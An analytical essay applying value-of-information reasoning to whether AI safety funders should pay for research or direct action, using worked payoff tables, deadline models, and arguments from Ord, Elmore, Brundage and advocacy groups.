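# Research or direct action as transformative AI approaches: what an answer is worth when decisions come first

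## The choice between finding out and acting

A foundation that wants advanced artificial intelligence to turn out well and has a single budget can pay for two broad kinds of work. It can pay people to find out which risks are serious, which laws would help, and which safety methods deserve backing, or it can pay people to act on whatever already looks best. Governments and AI companies face the same choice, as do individuals deciding how to spend their working lives. The choice is awkward because some important decisions about AI may be made within a few years, before research that could improve them is finished.

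In this debate, research is work meant to find out what to do. Direct action is work meant to change outcomes itself, such as advocacy, policy, safety engineering or building organisations. The distinction depends on the work's purpose. Engineers who train a model to resist misuse are taking direct action, even if their employer calls them researchers. A team that compares training methods so that a funder knows which one to back is doing research. Many projects do both.

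Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Nobody knows when it will arrive. A person's timelines are their probability distribution over the arrival date. For example, someone might put 20 per cent on the next five years, 30 per cent on the five after that, and spread the rest over the century. A decision point is the time when someone makes a choice, or after which changing it would be too difficult or expensive. Many decision points will come well before transformative AI does, such as when a parliament votes on a bill, a company releases a model, or a foundation closes a grant round.

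### What an answer is worth

Suppose the foundation has narrowed its options to two. Programme A campaigns for binding laws on AI developers, and Programme B builds safety tools that developers can choose to adopt. Which is better depends on whether legislators are willing to act in time, which the foundation does not know. In world X they are, so the campaign does a great deal of good, and the tools add nothing because the law would have forced developers to build their own. In world Y legislators will not act whatever anyone tells them, so the campaign achieves nothing and only the tools help. The foundation thinks X somewhat more likely than Y and scores the results on its own scale.

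| | World X (probability 0.6) | World Y (probability 0.4) | Expected result if chosen now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Programme B | 0 | 80 | 32 |

If the foundation has to choose today, it should choose A, for an expected 60. If it could find out which world it was in before choosing, it would fund A in X and B in Y, so before hearing the answer it can expect 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 80 = 92. The difference between the expected results with and without the answer, 32, is the value of information.

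All of the 32 comes from world Y. In world X, the foundation would fund the campaign with or without the answer, so by its own estimate there is a 60 per cent chance that the answer will change nothing. The answer is still worth a lot, because in the other 40 per cent of cases it stops the foundation from spending its whole budget on a campaign with no prospects.

Being very unsure about something does not by itself make the answer valuable. If the table's value for the campaign in world Y were 90 instead, perhaps because the campaign sways companies even when legislators ignore it, A would be the better programme in both worlds. The foundation would be just as unsure which world it is in, but it would fund A whatever the answer, so the expected value would be 96 with or without the answer, and the answer would be worth 0. Many interesting questions about AI are probably like this for the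 people who have to make the choices.

The value of learning the truth depends on the foundation's beliefs as well as the payoffs. With the original table, a foundation that was 95 per cent sure of X would gain only 4. The gain is largest, at about 44, for a foundation that gives X a probability of about 44 per cent, because the two programmes then look equally good.

The foundation also has to pay for the study out of the same budget. If results scale with money, a perfect study that took a tenth of the budget would leave an expected result of 0.9 × 92, or about 83, compared with 60 for choosing without a study. Such a study would be worth buying as long as it took less than about 35 per cent of the budget.

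Real studies make mistakes, and their value drops quickly as they become less accurate. In this example, a study that identifies the right world four times in five is worth 13.6, less than half the 32 for a perfect study. A study that is right three times in five is worth nothing. Even if it pointed to Y, the foundation would end up at even odds between the worlds, and at even odds A (worth 50) still beats B (worth 40). The foundation would therefore choose A whatever the study found. These figures all assume that the results arrive before the grant goes out.

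### Howard's clairvoyant

Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineering professor, worked out this way of valuing an answer in his 1966 paper "Information Value Theory" (reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, 1984). Claude Shannon's theory of information, developed for communications, measures a message only by how improbable it is. Howard objected that this ignores what is at stake. Going broke on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper may be equally improbable, and so carry the same amount of information in Shannon's sense, but going broke matters far more.

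Howard imagined a clairvoyant who, for a fee, reveals an unknown quantity to someone about to make a decision. The most that person should pay is the expected profit with the clairvoyant's help minus the expected profit without it. No real study can do better than a clairvoyant, so this figure is the most that any study of the same question can be worth. Howard compared it to the Carnot engine, the ideal heat engine against which engineers judge real ones.

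His example is a company bidding for a contract. It does not know what the job will cost (anything from 0 to 1, all values equally likely) or what its lowest rival will bid (anything from 0 to 2, again equally likely). Without further information, its best bid is 1.25 and its expected profit is 27/96, or about 0.28. Learning its own cost beforehand would add 1/96 to the expected profit, while learning the rival's bid would add 27/96, doubling it.

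Knowing the rival's bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost, although the range of uncertainty about the bid is only twice as wide. A company that knows the bid can bid just under it, whereas even an exact figure for the cost would be worth little. Learning both numbers is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values, so a question that looks nearly worthless alone can be worth slightly more once a related question has been answered.

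Howard's company knows its options and what each outcome pays, but people choosing between AI programmes have to guess at the payoffs and often at the list of programmes too. Though nobody could fill in the foundation's table with much confidence, the table is still useful for checking whether any plausible answer would change the choice.

### Ord on when to do the work

In Howard's bidding problem, the company learns a number and then bids, and dates play no part. In July 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord asked, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, how the value of work to reduce existential risk depends on when people do it. Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or its long-term potential, and AI was his main example.

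The reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness. It is hard to tell how likely distant threats are, what form they will take, or how one could influence them. He describes someone who spends a decade on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that AI was not the most critical risk, or that she had worked on the wrong part of it. It might also turn out that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. She could not have known any of this at the start, but she could have relied less on luck.

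Against this Ord sets four considerations that favour starting early.

- **Course setting** means finding out that an effort is heading the wrong way and turning it. If a community is training specialists for one risk when it needs generalists, it gains far more from learning this in the first year than in the tenth.
- **Self-improvement** covers education, better management and anything else that raises a person's or an organisation's abilities for good at little upkeep. The earlier it happens, the longer the benefit lasts.
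- **Growth** is work that produces more workers or more money later. Invested funds might double in two or three decades. Recruiting can do much better, and Ord thought an early hour of it could well bring back a hundred hours, though he warned that a movement which grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.
- **Serial depth** is the length of a chain of steps that people can only take in order, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. Hiring more people at the end does not shorten such a chain. Ord was least sure of this one, since the business examples he knew of needed a couple of years' head start at most.

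The foundation's table illustrates the case for course setting. Suppose the foundation will make the same grant every year for ten years, the world stays the same, and the foundation learns nothing from the results. The answer is then worth 320 before the first grant and 32 before the last.

Ord gave rough sizes for these effects. He thought it quite plausible that early research on a specific risk would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and equally plausible that early work on growth, or on pointing everyone in a better direction, would be worth ten times as much as the same work done later. These were guesses with no model behind them, and he suggested that there might be a lot to gain from building one.

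Ord wanted to postpone specialised work on particular dangers, including a good deal of safety engineering, but he wanted course setting done early. Course setting is research in the sense defined above, and he counted his own essay as part of it. He also made room for some early specialist research where it helps people judge whether a risk is credible, gives the subject enough academic standing to draw in many more researchers, or gives a young movement something concrete to raise money for. He therefore favoured early work of either kind, research or direct action, when its results will still be useful after plans change, rather than acting now and studying later. Money, political influence and a sound sense of direction will still be useful then, but a technical fix for one imagined system may not be.

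The argument depends heavily on when advanced AI is expected to arrive. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Their median estimate gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, while a subgroup of leading AI researchers gave 2050. He therefore assumed that most of the risk was about 25 to 35 years away. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Ord in August 2026, reports that Ord's median for transformative AI is now 2038, about twelve years off, and that Ord cannot rule out its arrival within nine months. Twelve years would once have counted as short. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalls that before ChatGPT's release, "short timelines" meant that very advanced AI might arrive in as little as 10 or 20 years.

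The survey's 2040 and Ord's 2038 are close together, although they come from different people and refer to somewhat different thresholds. Less time remains mostly because years have passed. On Ord's reasoning, this strengthens the case for specialised work, because the threat is nearer and easier to see, and weakens the case for slow compounding. Money that doubles in 25 years grows by only about 40 per cent in 12.

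### Five positions

People who accept everything above still disagree about what to do with the next grant or the next working year. Some would act on current beliefs, which for the foundation means taking the 60, because they think the important answers are already known or that better ones will come too late to use. Others want quick studies, lasting weeks or months, of the few questions on which a wrong guess would do the most harm. Another option is an adaptive strategy, which starts programme A now and states in advance what evidence would move the money to B. Those who favour punting would leave any question that can wait to later researchers, who will have more capable AI to help them. Some people worry most about backfire, in which an action meant to reduce a risk raises it or makes later remedies harder. They would replace the 0 in the foundation's table with a negative number, which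 makes finding out worth more than 32.

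## How a deadline cuts the value of an answer

The foundation gains 32 from learning which world it is in only if it learns this before the decision point. Suppose that point is the day legislators and companies settle the main rules for advanced AI, and only the programme the foundation is running that day matters. An answer is then worth the full 32 if it arrives the day before and nothing if it arrives the day after.

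*Ideal Reformulation of Belief Networks*, a paper on how a computer should divide its time between preparing a calculation and running it, gives a result a fixed value up to the deadline and none afterwards. The result's expected value is therefore the fixed value multiplied by the chance of finishing in time. The paper treats the deadline as known and the length of the calculation as uncertain. With AI, the date of the decision point is probably more uncertain than the length of a study, so we assume that the foundation knows how long its study will take but not when the decision point will come.

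The simplest assumption about the date is that the decision point has the same chance of arriving in any year that begins with the decision still open. If the median wait is three years, that chance is about 21 per cent, and the chance that a study arrives in time halves with every three years it takes.

| Length of study | Chance that it arrives in time | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 94% | 30 |
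| 1 year | 79% | 25 |
| 3 years | 50% | 16 |
| 5 years | 31% | 10 |

The three-year median is illustrative, as is every other number in this model that doesn't come from a named work, but it is not an extreme choice. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites leaders of AI companies who forecast human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and warns that on the shortest credible timelines many of the preparations it recommends may not be ready in time.

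A constant rate works well for surprises, such as a sudden jump in capabilities or an accident that forces a government to act, but poorly for votes and grant rounds, because people know their dates in advance. If the foundation knew that the decision was exactly three years away, a study lasting two years and eleven months would be worth 32, and one lasting three years and one month would be worth nothing.

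This affects which studies are worth the risk. Suppose one study certainly takes two years, while another has even odds of finishing almost at once or taking four years. If the decision point arrives at the constant rate, the second study is worth slightly more, about 22 against 20. If it is known to arrive in three years, the first is worth 32 and the second 16. *Comparisons of Sequential Experiments for Additively Separable Problems* (2024) proves in general that people who discount the future prefer information whose arrival date varies more, given the same average date. In the constant-rate model, the yearly risk of a decision point acts as a discount rate.

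### If action waits for the study

Suppose the foundation spends nothing until the study is finished. If the answer comes before the decision point, the foundation funds the right programme and can expect 92. If the decision point comes first, it has no programme running and gets 0. Waiting is therefore worth 92 × p, where p is the chance that the answer arrives in time, compared with 60 for choosing programme A today.

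Waiting is better only while p is above 60/92, or about 65 per cent. With a three-year median, the study must therefore take less than about 1.85 years. With a ten-year median, the foundation could wait up to about 6.2 years. These limits assume a perfect study. If the study identifies the right world four times in five, the limit under a three-year median drops to less than eleven months.

Conservation biologists face a similar choice when a species is losing habitat that nobody has mapped well. *Predicting the optimal amount of time to spend learning* (Camaclang, Chadès and colleagues, 2022) models an agency that can in practice designate protected land only once, so it must decide how long to survey first. Surveys improve the map, but habitat disappears at a constant rate in the meantime. The share of habitat left falls along the same curve as the foundation's chance of being in time.

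At the loss rate of 0.008 a year used for koalas in part of south-east Queensland, the best time to spend surveying was between 0 and 35 years, depending on how fast surveys improve the map and how much land the agency would protect by mistake. For northern abalone, shellfish that poachers take off Canada's west coast, the best time was between 0 and about 6 years at a poaching rate of 0.1 a year, at most 2 years at 0.3, and at most 1 year at 0.5. A decision point with a three-year median corresponds to a rate of 0.23, which is within the abalone range, while the koala rate would correspond to a median of nearly 87 years.

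Camaclang and colleagues had to invent their learning curves, since nobody knew how quickly surveys would improve the maps. At high rates of loss the choice of curve hardly mattered, because protecting the land almost at once was best under every curve they tried. Above a certain rate of loss, which depends on how much the earliest surveys improve the maps, any delay loses more than it gains.

However, delay can sometimes be the better choice. *Waiting can be an optimal conservation strategy, even in a crisis discipline* presents calculations for forest restoration in South Australia and Paraguay, where the best plan included substantial delays and left birds better off than spending the money at the start. Money held back can gain value through interest, learning or growing capacity. But the foundation's resources would have to grow by about 26 per cent a year just to offset the risk of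 missing the decision point. Invested funds do not grow that fast, though resources spent on recruiting might, if Ord's guess about the returns is right.

### If action goes ahead

The foundation can also start programme A today while paying for the study. If the study finishes before the decision point and indicates world Y, the foundation moves its money to B. If the study is late, A is still running. If switching costs little, the expected result is 60 + 32 × p, which is 85 with a one-year study, 76 with a three-year study and 70 with a five-year study.

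The study now costs only its own budget, because nothing stops while it runs. A one-year study is worth funding if it takes less than about 30 per cent of the foundation's money, and a five-year study if it takes less than about 14 per cent. If the foundation instead waited for the five-year study to finish, it would get 29, less than half of what it would get by funding A without a study.

Acting while studying is therefore always better than waiting when switching loses nothing, and the only reasons to wait are losses from switching or from acting in the first place. Eckermann and Willan showed in *Health Economics* in 2007 that the costs of reversing a decision reduce the value of information once someone has adopted a new treatment. If moving from A to B takes 20 off B's result, through broken contracts or lost allies, the value of a perfect, immediate answer drops from 32 to 24.

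The foundation should wait for a one-year study only if the switching cost is above about 39, roughly half of everything that B could achieve. For a three-month study, a moderate switching cost of about 9 is enough, because the risk of missing the decision point in three months is small. For a three-year study no switching cost is large enough, since even a foundation that could never change its mind would do better to choose A now. This is the relevant calculation when the first step is irreversible, such as a law that nobody could repeal, or when a small organisation's staff cannot do both jobs.

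While a trial runs, a health service must decide whether to offer the new drug only to patients in the trial or to everyone on condition that the trial takes place. Health economists have worked through both cases in detail. The standard calculation of a trial's value assumes that results are available at once. Hall, Edlin and colleagues (2012), in *Expected Net Present Value of Sample Information*, instead simulated a trial of uncertain length and counted what happened to patients inside and outside it until the results came out.

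One example is a hypothetical trial in which 2,000 women with an aggressive form of breast cancer received standard care, with or without the drug bevacizumab. Whenever the corrected value was positive, the standard figure was higher, and it would have been higher even if the trial had cost nothing. At some prices the corrected value was negative, because the result would not have changed the decision. The results might also arrive after the drug's useful life had ended.

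On the assumed evidence, the drug cost about £90,000 for each year of healthy life it added. If the health service was willing to pay somewhat less than that, restricting the drug to the trial was the better policy. As the amount it would pay rose above £90,000, the value of that restriction fell rapidly, because patients outside the trial were missing a treatment that already looked worthwhile. The value of offering the drug to everyone during the trial fell much more slowly. The exact figures matter little, because the drug's benefit was an expert guess and the calculation left out the trial's cost. Likewise, the better the foundation's current favourite looks, the more the foundation loses by holding it back until a study reports.

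### The four factors

An answer that arrives in time can still fail to help. The people who make the decision may ignore it, or they may already have learned the same thing from the news. A simple formula includes both possibilities:

value of a study = V × p × q × (1 − r) − cost

V is the value of the answer if somebody uses it, p is the chance that it arrives in time, q is the chance that it changes the decision, and r is the chance that it would have come anyway. The cost is in the same units as V.

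In the foundation's case, q is the chance that the foundation follows the study's answer when that answer calls for a change. The 32 already allows for the 60 per cent chance that the study will point to world X and leave the foundation funding A, so counting that chance again in q would understate the study's value.

If q and r are each one half, the one-year study is worth 32 × 0.79 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6, before subtracting its cost. The delay removes only about 7 of the original 32, while q and r remove another 19. If the foundation runs A in the meantime, the study is worth buying only if it takes less than about 10 per cent of the budget. The limit was 35 per cent for a perfect, immediate answer that everyone would follow.

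Much of the dispute over AI research is about these factors. The value of p depends on how much time is left, q on whether evidence changes what decision-makers do, and r on what events will teach without any study. AI systems that are capable researchers would affect both p and r, since they could finish a study sooner and could also answer the question later if nobody studied it now. Two people who agree about the stakes and the dates can still disagree widely about what a study is worth. The one-year study is worth about 21 if q is 0.9 and r is 0.1, but 1 if q is 0.2 and r is 0.8.

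### When the factors move together

Multiplying the four numbers is safe only if they are independent. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, measured what goes wrong when they are not. They had a language model decide within seconds whether a simulated laboratory should accept or reject a sample. If the answer came late, the laboratory rejected the sample automatically.

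Multiplying the average gain from an answer by the share of answers that arrive in time can overestimate the gain delivered. Suppose answers improve on automatic rejection by 0.2 on average, and half arrive in time. Multiplying gives an expected gain of 0.1. But if the model is slowest on the cases where its answers help most, on-time answers might gain 0.05 on average while late ones would have gained 0.35, and the gain delivered is only 0.025. When all the answers are valid, the overestimate equals the on-time share times the late share times the difference between the two average gains, here 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075.

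Something similar happened in their experiment. Across 1,200 decisions with a 2.1-second limit, Claude Haiku 5.5's reasoning mode gained about 0.25 on answers that came late and about 0.05 on those that came on time. Multiplying the averages gave about twice the value that reasoning delivered. The researchers detected no such effect with Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose quick answers were already good.

The arithmetic applies to any set of studies, not only simulated samples. Suppose a funder commissions many studies worth 32 on average, and half of them report in time. The formula gives 16 per study. But if the studies that report in time are the easy ones, worth 16 on average, and the late ones are worth 48, the funder gets only 8 per study. Hard questions about AI are probably often both slower to answer and more important, so a funder should estimate p and V for each study separately instead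 of multiplying averages.

There is also a link between p and r, because a later decision point gives both the study and events more time to supply the answer. Suppose free information, like the decision point, arrives at a constant rate and has an even chance of coming first. If the one-year study finishes in time, the chance that events also supply the answer by the decision point is 60 per cent, not 50, so the study is worth 5 instead of 6. For a three-year study the chance is 75 per cent, and the value is 2 instead of 4. The formula therefore overstates the value of slow studies on questions that events will probably settle.

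### Decisions in series

The model has a single decision point, but the important choices about AI will be spread over years. Health services also make many decisions over time, one for each patient. When analysts counted the patients who would benefit from a trial's results, they used to subtract only those in the trial. *Time and expected value of sample information wait for no patient* (2008) corrects this by also subtracting everyone treated outside the trial while it runs. A late answer therefore keeps its value only for decisions that haven't yet been made.

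tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, proposes treating AI decisions the same way, as a distribution instead of a deadline. The post reports a rough spread that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, endorsed in conversation. He put 15 per cent of the importance of all decisions before 2029, 25 per cent in 2029–2032, 20 per cent in 2033–2036 and 40 per cent later. His decisions come noticeably later than his capability milestones, since humans would still have major choices to make after AI systems had automated AI research.

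tlevin then adjusts for leverage, meaning how much an extra unit of work changes the outcome. Work counts for three times as much if the important decisions come before 2029 as it does if they come in 2029–2036, because few people are working on the problem yet and it is clearer which companies and governments to influence. After 2036 it counts for a third as much. The weighted shares are about 44, 24, 19 and 13 per cent. tlevin says these multipliers may be totally wrong.

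Applied to a perfect answer worth 32, with the study starting in January 2027, the three assumptions give these values:

| Study reports at the end of | One decision point, three-year median | Greenblatt's spread | Spread weighted for leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 20 | 27 | 18 |
| 2032 | 8 | 19 | 10 |
| 2036 | 3 | 13 | 4 |

Slow research looks far better when the decisions are spread out over time, but applying the leverage weights removes nearly all of that gain, and the result is close to that of the simple model with its three-year deadline. Choosing r needs care when the weights are used, because later years get lower weights partly on the expectation that more people will take up the problem if there is time. If those people would also find the answer, combining a low r with low weights for later years counts the same fact twice.

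The weights are also open to dispute. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that the value of work depends on both its type and the date. Detailed plans that use existing techniques look most valuable if time is short, while some work that is useful only on long timelines still has to start now. V may therefore rise or fall with the date of the decision, and a single multiplier for all research can't reflect this.

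### Answers that last and answers that expire

Some answers are useful even after the decision they were meant for. If a late answer kept half its value, a three-year study would be worth 24 instead of 16, and a five-year study 21 instead of 10. Knowledge of which institutions can enforce a rule on AI companies might stay useful, because governments could draw on it when they amend laws. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* makes a related case for unfinished research, which AI systems may be able to continue.

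Other answers go out of date before anyone needs them. Philips, Claxton and Palmer (2008), in *The Half-Life of Truth*, found that analysts better estimate the value of medical research when they model future change explicitly. The loss of value can be severe in a field that changes as fast as AI. Suppose the foundation commissions a three-month study of how current AI models behave, and the findings lose half their relevance every year. With a decision point at the three-year median, the answer is worth about 7.5 instead of 30. The study will almost certainly be finished in time, but companies will have replaced the models it describes before the decision is made. If the foundation can tell when the decision will come, it is best to start such a study shortly beforehand.

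### Partial answers

The figures so far are for studies that are always right. If the one-year study picks the right world only four times in five, it is worth less than 3 when q and r are both one half, and a study that is right three times in five never changes the foundation's choice.

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, modelled a funder unsure whether human-level AI would come around 2027 or around 2039. When the funder went from near certainty in the later date to near certainty in the earlier one and changed its spending to match, the modelled result improved by 40 per cent. Shifts of less than ten percentage points in the funder's probabilities brought little or no gain. Cook guessed the parameters, so the ten-point threshold is uncertain.

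Accuracy usually takes time, so a deadline also affects how thorough a study should be. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs* examines this problem for chemical safety tests, which differ in duration, cost and how much they reveal. The next table does the same for the foundation, assuming that longer studies are more accurate but that each extra bit of time adds less accuracy.

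| Length of study | How often it is right | Value with no deadline | Value, ten-year median | Value, three-year median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 80% | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| 1 year | 90% | 23 | 21 | 18 |
| 3 years | 97% | 29 | 24 | 15 |
| 5 years | 99% | 31 | 22 | 10 |

With no deadline, the longest study is best. If the median time until the deadline is ten years, the three-year study is best, and if the median is three years, the one-year study is best. At the three-year median, even the three-month study is better than the five-year study, although it is wrong one time in five and the five-year study is almost never wrong.

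A long study loses less value to a deadline if it produces usable results along the way. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a 1995 paper on machines that must act under time limits, distinguishes deadlines that come without notice from those announced in advance by a signal, called a herald. A foundation that has a herald, such as a published date for a vote, can stop a study and act on what it has. Without one, it can act on interim findings as they arrive, provided that it can easily change course. If the five-year study in the table also gave an interim answer after three months that was right 80% of the time, its value under a three-year median would rise from about 10 to about 18.

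## The case for acting on current beliefs

The foundation in the tables does not know which of its two programmes is better. Many campaigners, by contrast, think the evidence already shows what to do, so they expect another study to do no more than confirm their current course.

### Elmore's argument

Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, a group that protests and lobbies for an indefinite pause in the development of the most advanced AI models. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) claims that people have known for at least two years that the risk of an AI catastrophe is too high and too close. She thinks that is enough reason to stop debating dates and work on solutions.

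The next step in the argument is that a strong intervention doesn't change with each new forecast. PauseAI asks for the same thing whether AI develops as fast as people expected or faster. If someone's plan changes every time a company releases a better model, the plan is fragile, and Elmore would have them replace it instead of refining their forecast. It follows that most timeline updates don't change what is worth doing.

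She also thinks timeline debates do damage, because people give up projects that might peak in 2029 and spend months looking for something faster, which usually turns out worse. In her view, they treat their median date as a hard deadline and forget both the good the project would do before then and the chance that AI arrives later. Her example came from PauseAI, where some people thought protests took too long and wanted to concentrate on going viral on social media.

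Elmore allows that a good timeline estimate can help people plan their own work and can be useful for outreach, but she objects to constant revision. Her argument is mostly about dates, and a campaigner for a pause might be wrong about other things too. In a reply to her, Matrice Jacobine listed some: whether it is technically easy to make AI do what its developers intend, whether regulation would end up serving the companies it was meant to control, and whether slowing AI matters more than the United States staying ahead of China. Depending on the answers, a pause could be a much better or much worse idea, regardless of when transformative AI arrives.

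When another commenter suggested forecasting which kinds of AI will exist, Elmore answered that knowledge of the future is too coarse to plan around. Campaigners are right to ignore studies they expect to be too unreliable to change their decision. But Elmore's argument is much less convincing for questions with better evidence, such as how inspectors have checked compliance with past treaties.

### Researchers and advocates

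The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was set up to persuade the US Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. In 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote in *Please Donate to CAIP (Post 1 of 7 on AI Governance)* that it would have to close unless it found new money within 30 days. In the rest of the series, he argues that funders of AI governance pay for too much research and too little advocacy. By his count, US AI governance employed the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

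Green-Lowe blamed CAIP's loss of funding partly on grantmakers who relied too heavily on one person's loss of interest in the organisation and seemed to have no formal criteria. The funders' reasons are not public and may have been good.

Researchers make up 78 per cent of the people he counted, which looks lopsided next to the model, where even a perfect and immediate study was worth at most 35 per cent of the foundation's budget. But the model describes one funder choosing between two programmes, and the head count depends on who is classed as a researcher. Someone who drafts a bill for a legislator may work at a research institute and still be taking direct action in the sense used here. The count is good evidence that few people lobby for AI safety laws, but it doesn't show how many should.

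The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, spent most of its history on technical research into how to make advanced AI safe. In 2024 it put policy and communications ahead of that research because it had concluded that technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time. Elmore's reason for acting now is different, since she thinks more forecasting would not change what to do. A technical solution would have mattered enormously had it arrived, so in the formula's terms MIRI faced a huge V and a p close to zero. Much of MIRI's earlier work also counts as direct action under the definition used here, since a method for controlling AI would itself change outcomes. MIRI's move is therefore weak evidence against a three-month study of which law to campaign for.

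*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a July 2026 post by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, argues more broadly that the field knows enough to act. Companies and governments have not adopted measures that experts agreed on long ago. No government requires firms that make synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, although the US government's AI plan mentions the idea. SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, gave its highest score, 35 per cent, to Anthropic. A company that adopted every good practice already in use in the industry would score 59 per cent.

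That rating supports the case for action, since companies could improve a lot without any new ideas. But no company's current practices would earn the other 41 points, so someone still has to work out how to earn them.

The post attributes the delay to the people in charge not having taken in the problem. Its author estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, and suggests that US AI governance should have one advocate, or even three, for every researcher. Both the estimate and the ratio are guesses. The author runs an advocacy organisation and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly. Green-Lowe and Elmore also lead advocacy groups, so they have first-hand knowledge but also an interest in the conclusion, just as researchers have an interest in the opposite one.

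### Brundage's change of mind

Miles Brundage made a milder version of Elmore's argument while he worked on policy at OpenAI. In *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, Brundage (2022) wrote that research on timelines for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with very broad abilities, had already done most of its good. Surveys of AI researchers, books and government reports had made it respectable to expect AGI this century, and he thought slightly more evidence of the same kind was unlikely to persuade the remaining doubters.

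Knowing what was coming had also helped him less than one might expect. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues were confident that AI would get much better at language and images, but they still had to analyse each system when it appeared and get other organisations to coordinate. He thought some of the risks were impossible to anticipate.

His most important claim was that the right actions are mostly the same across any reasonable range of dates for AGI. He accepted that someone who expected AGI in one year should behave differently from someone who expected it in a hundred. For dates in between, he thought people should do the same things: improve risk assessment, get competent people into companies and governments, start serious regulation, and do basic safety and policy research. Since that list includes research, the post argues against only one kind of research.

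In October 2024 Brundage wrote that he had changed his mind and now thought most policymakers won't act unless they see a situation as urgent. If it really is urgent, he added, someone has to explain credibly why. His example was COVID-19, which arrived after many warnings about pandemic preparedness.

The reason he gave concerns persuasion. It is compatible with his old view that the best policies are the same on most timelines, and he did not argue against that view. If the reason and the view are both right, better forecasts of AGI would do little to help campaigners choose which policies to ask for, but could help them win those policies. Other people think that the date of AGI does change decisions, and the case for quick studies relies on their view.

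It is also unclear how well appeals to urgency work. Seifert, in *Most policymakers cannot feel a higher sense of urgency*, describes someone who wanted to tell diplomats that humanity could be over in two or three years. Seifert argues that policymakers are too varied for one alarming message, that such a message can backfire, and that people who want influence should make themselves useful instead. Elmore also dislikes using timelines to persuade people, because they cause panic and lead people to quibble with the forecast.

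### Why political work is hard to postpone

Political work has a long lead time, which is the time between starting a project and its first useful effect. Advocates have to get to know legislators, find allies, and agree on a proposal before a vote. An interruption can set the work back by more than the months it lasts. Green-Lowe warned that closing CAIP would damage its relationships with Congress and hinder later advocates. Elmore expects a frightening AI incident to help the case for a pause in AI development mainly if people have already heard that a pause could prevent such incidents.

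The length of the lead times is less clear. The environmental movement is over fifty years old, and the United Nations climate process has admitted 3,907 non-governmental organisations as observers, while AI safety governance has about 45 non-technical organisations and 500 people. If influence requires the scale of the environmental movement, the field is decades behind. But *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* also reports that governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency in four years. More recently, one employee of the campaign group ControlAI, working alone, formed a cross-party group of members of the Canadian parliament who signed ControlAI's statement, and hearings on the risks of superintelligence followed.

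Research has to finish at least one lead time before the decision point for the foundation to act on the answer. Suppose legislators will settle the rules in exactly three years, and either programme needs two and a half years to take effect. A one-year study is then worthless, even though it finishes two years before the vote. The foundation gets 0 if it waits for the study. If it starts programme A today, it gets 60, but it will be too late to switch by the time the study shows that programme B is better.

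The argument is much weaker when the date of the decision point is unknown. Suppose the decision point arrives at a constant rate, with a median wait of three years, and both programmes take two years to work.

| What the foundation does | No lead time | Two-year lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Starts A now, no study | 60 | 38 |
| Waits for a perfect one-year study | 73 | 46 |
| Starts A now and runs the study alongside | 85 | 54 |

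The lead time reduces every figure by the same 37 per cent, so their ranking doesn't change and the study is still worth having. The case for starting political work immediately is therefore strongest when dates are fixed, as they are for elections and treaty conferences.

### What would make research worthless

Decision theorists call an option dominant if it is the best choice in every plausible world, as the campaign was in the earlier example where the answer was worth 0. Anyone arguing for acting without further study has to show that some action is dominant, or close to it.

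Being close is enough for most purposes. The next table raises the campaign's result in world Y, where legislators refuse to act, and leaves the rest of the foundation's case unchanged. The last column assumes a one-year study, a three-year median wait for the decision point, q and r of one half, and a campaign that runs in the meantime.

| Campaign's result in world Y | Value of a perfect, immediate answer | Most the study is worth, as a share of the budget |
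|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 10% |
| 40 | 16 | 4% |
| 60 | 8 | 2% |
| 80 | 0 | 0% |

If a campaign achieves three-quarters as much as the safety tools even in the world that suits it least, a study can add very little. So an advocate only has to show that the campaign does fairly well where it isn't the best option.

Ryan Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent in roughly today's world, where perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to implement safety measures. With a strong, enforced international agreement and a slowdown, he put it at about 7 per cent. He has since raised the second figure to about 19 per cent, but the agreement still looks far better than the status quo. If these numbers are anywhere near right, the work that led to the revision changed the estimated size of the benefit but not the choice.

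But they measure the value of reaching an agreement, and an advocate can only make one slightly more likely. The increase might be tiny, or the agreement might come anyway. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* argues that substantial regulation is likely by default, so people should work on making it thoughtful and well-targeted instead of campaigning for it to happen. Suppose that in world X the laws have an even chance of passing without the foundation's campaign. That one assumption about what other people will do lowers the expected value of the campaign, which had looked close to dominant, to 30, slightly less than the 32 for the tools. A perfect answer is then worth 30.

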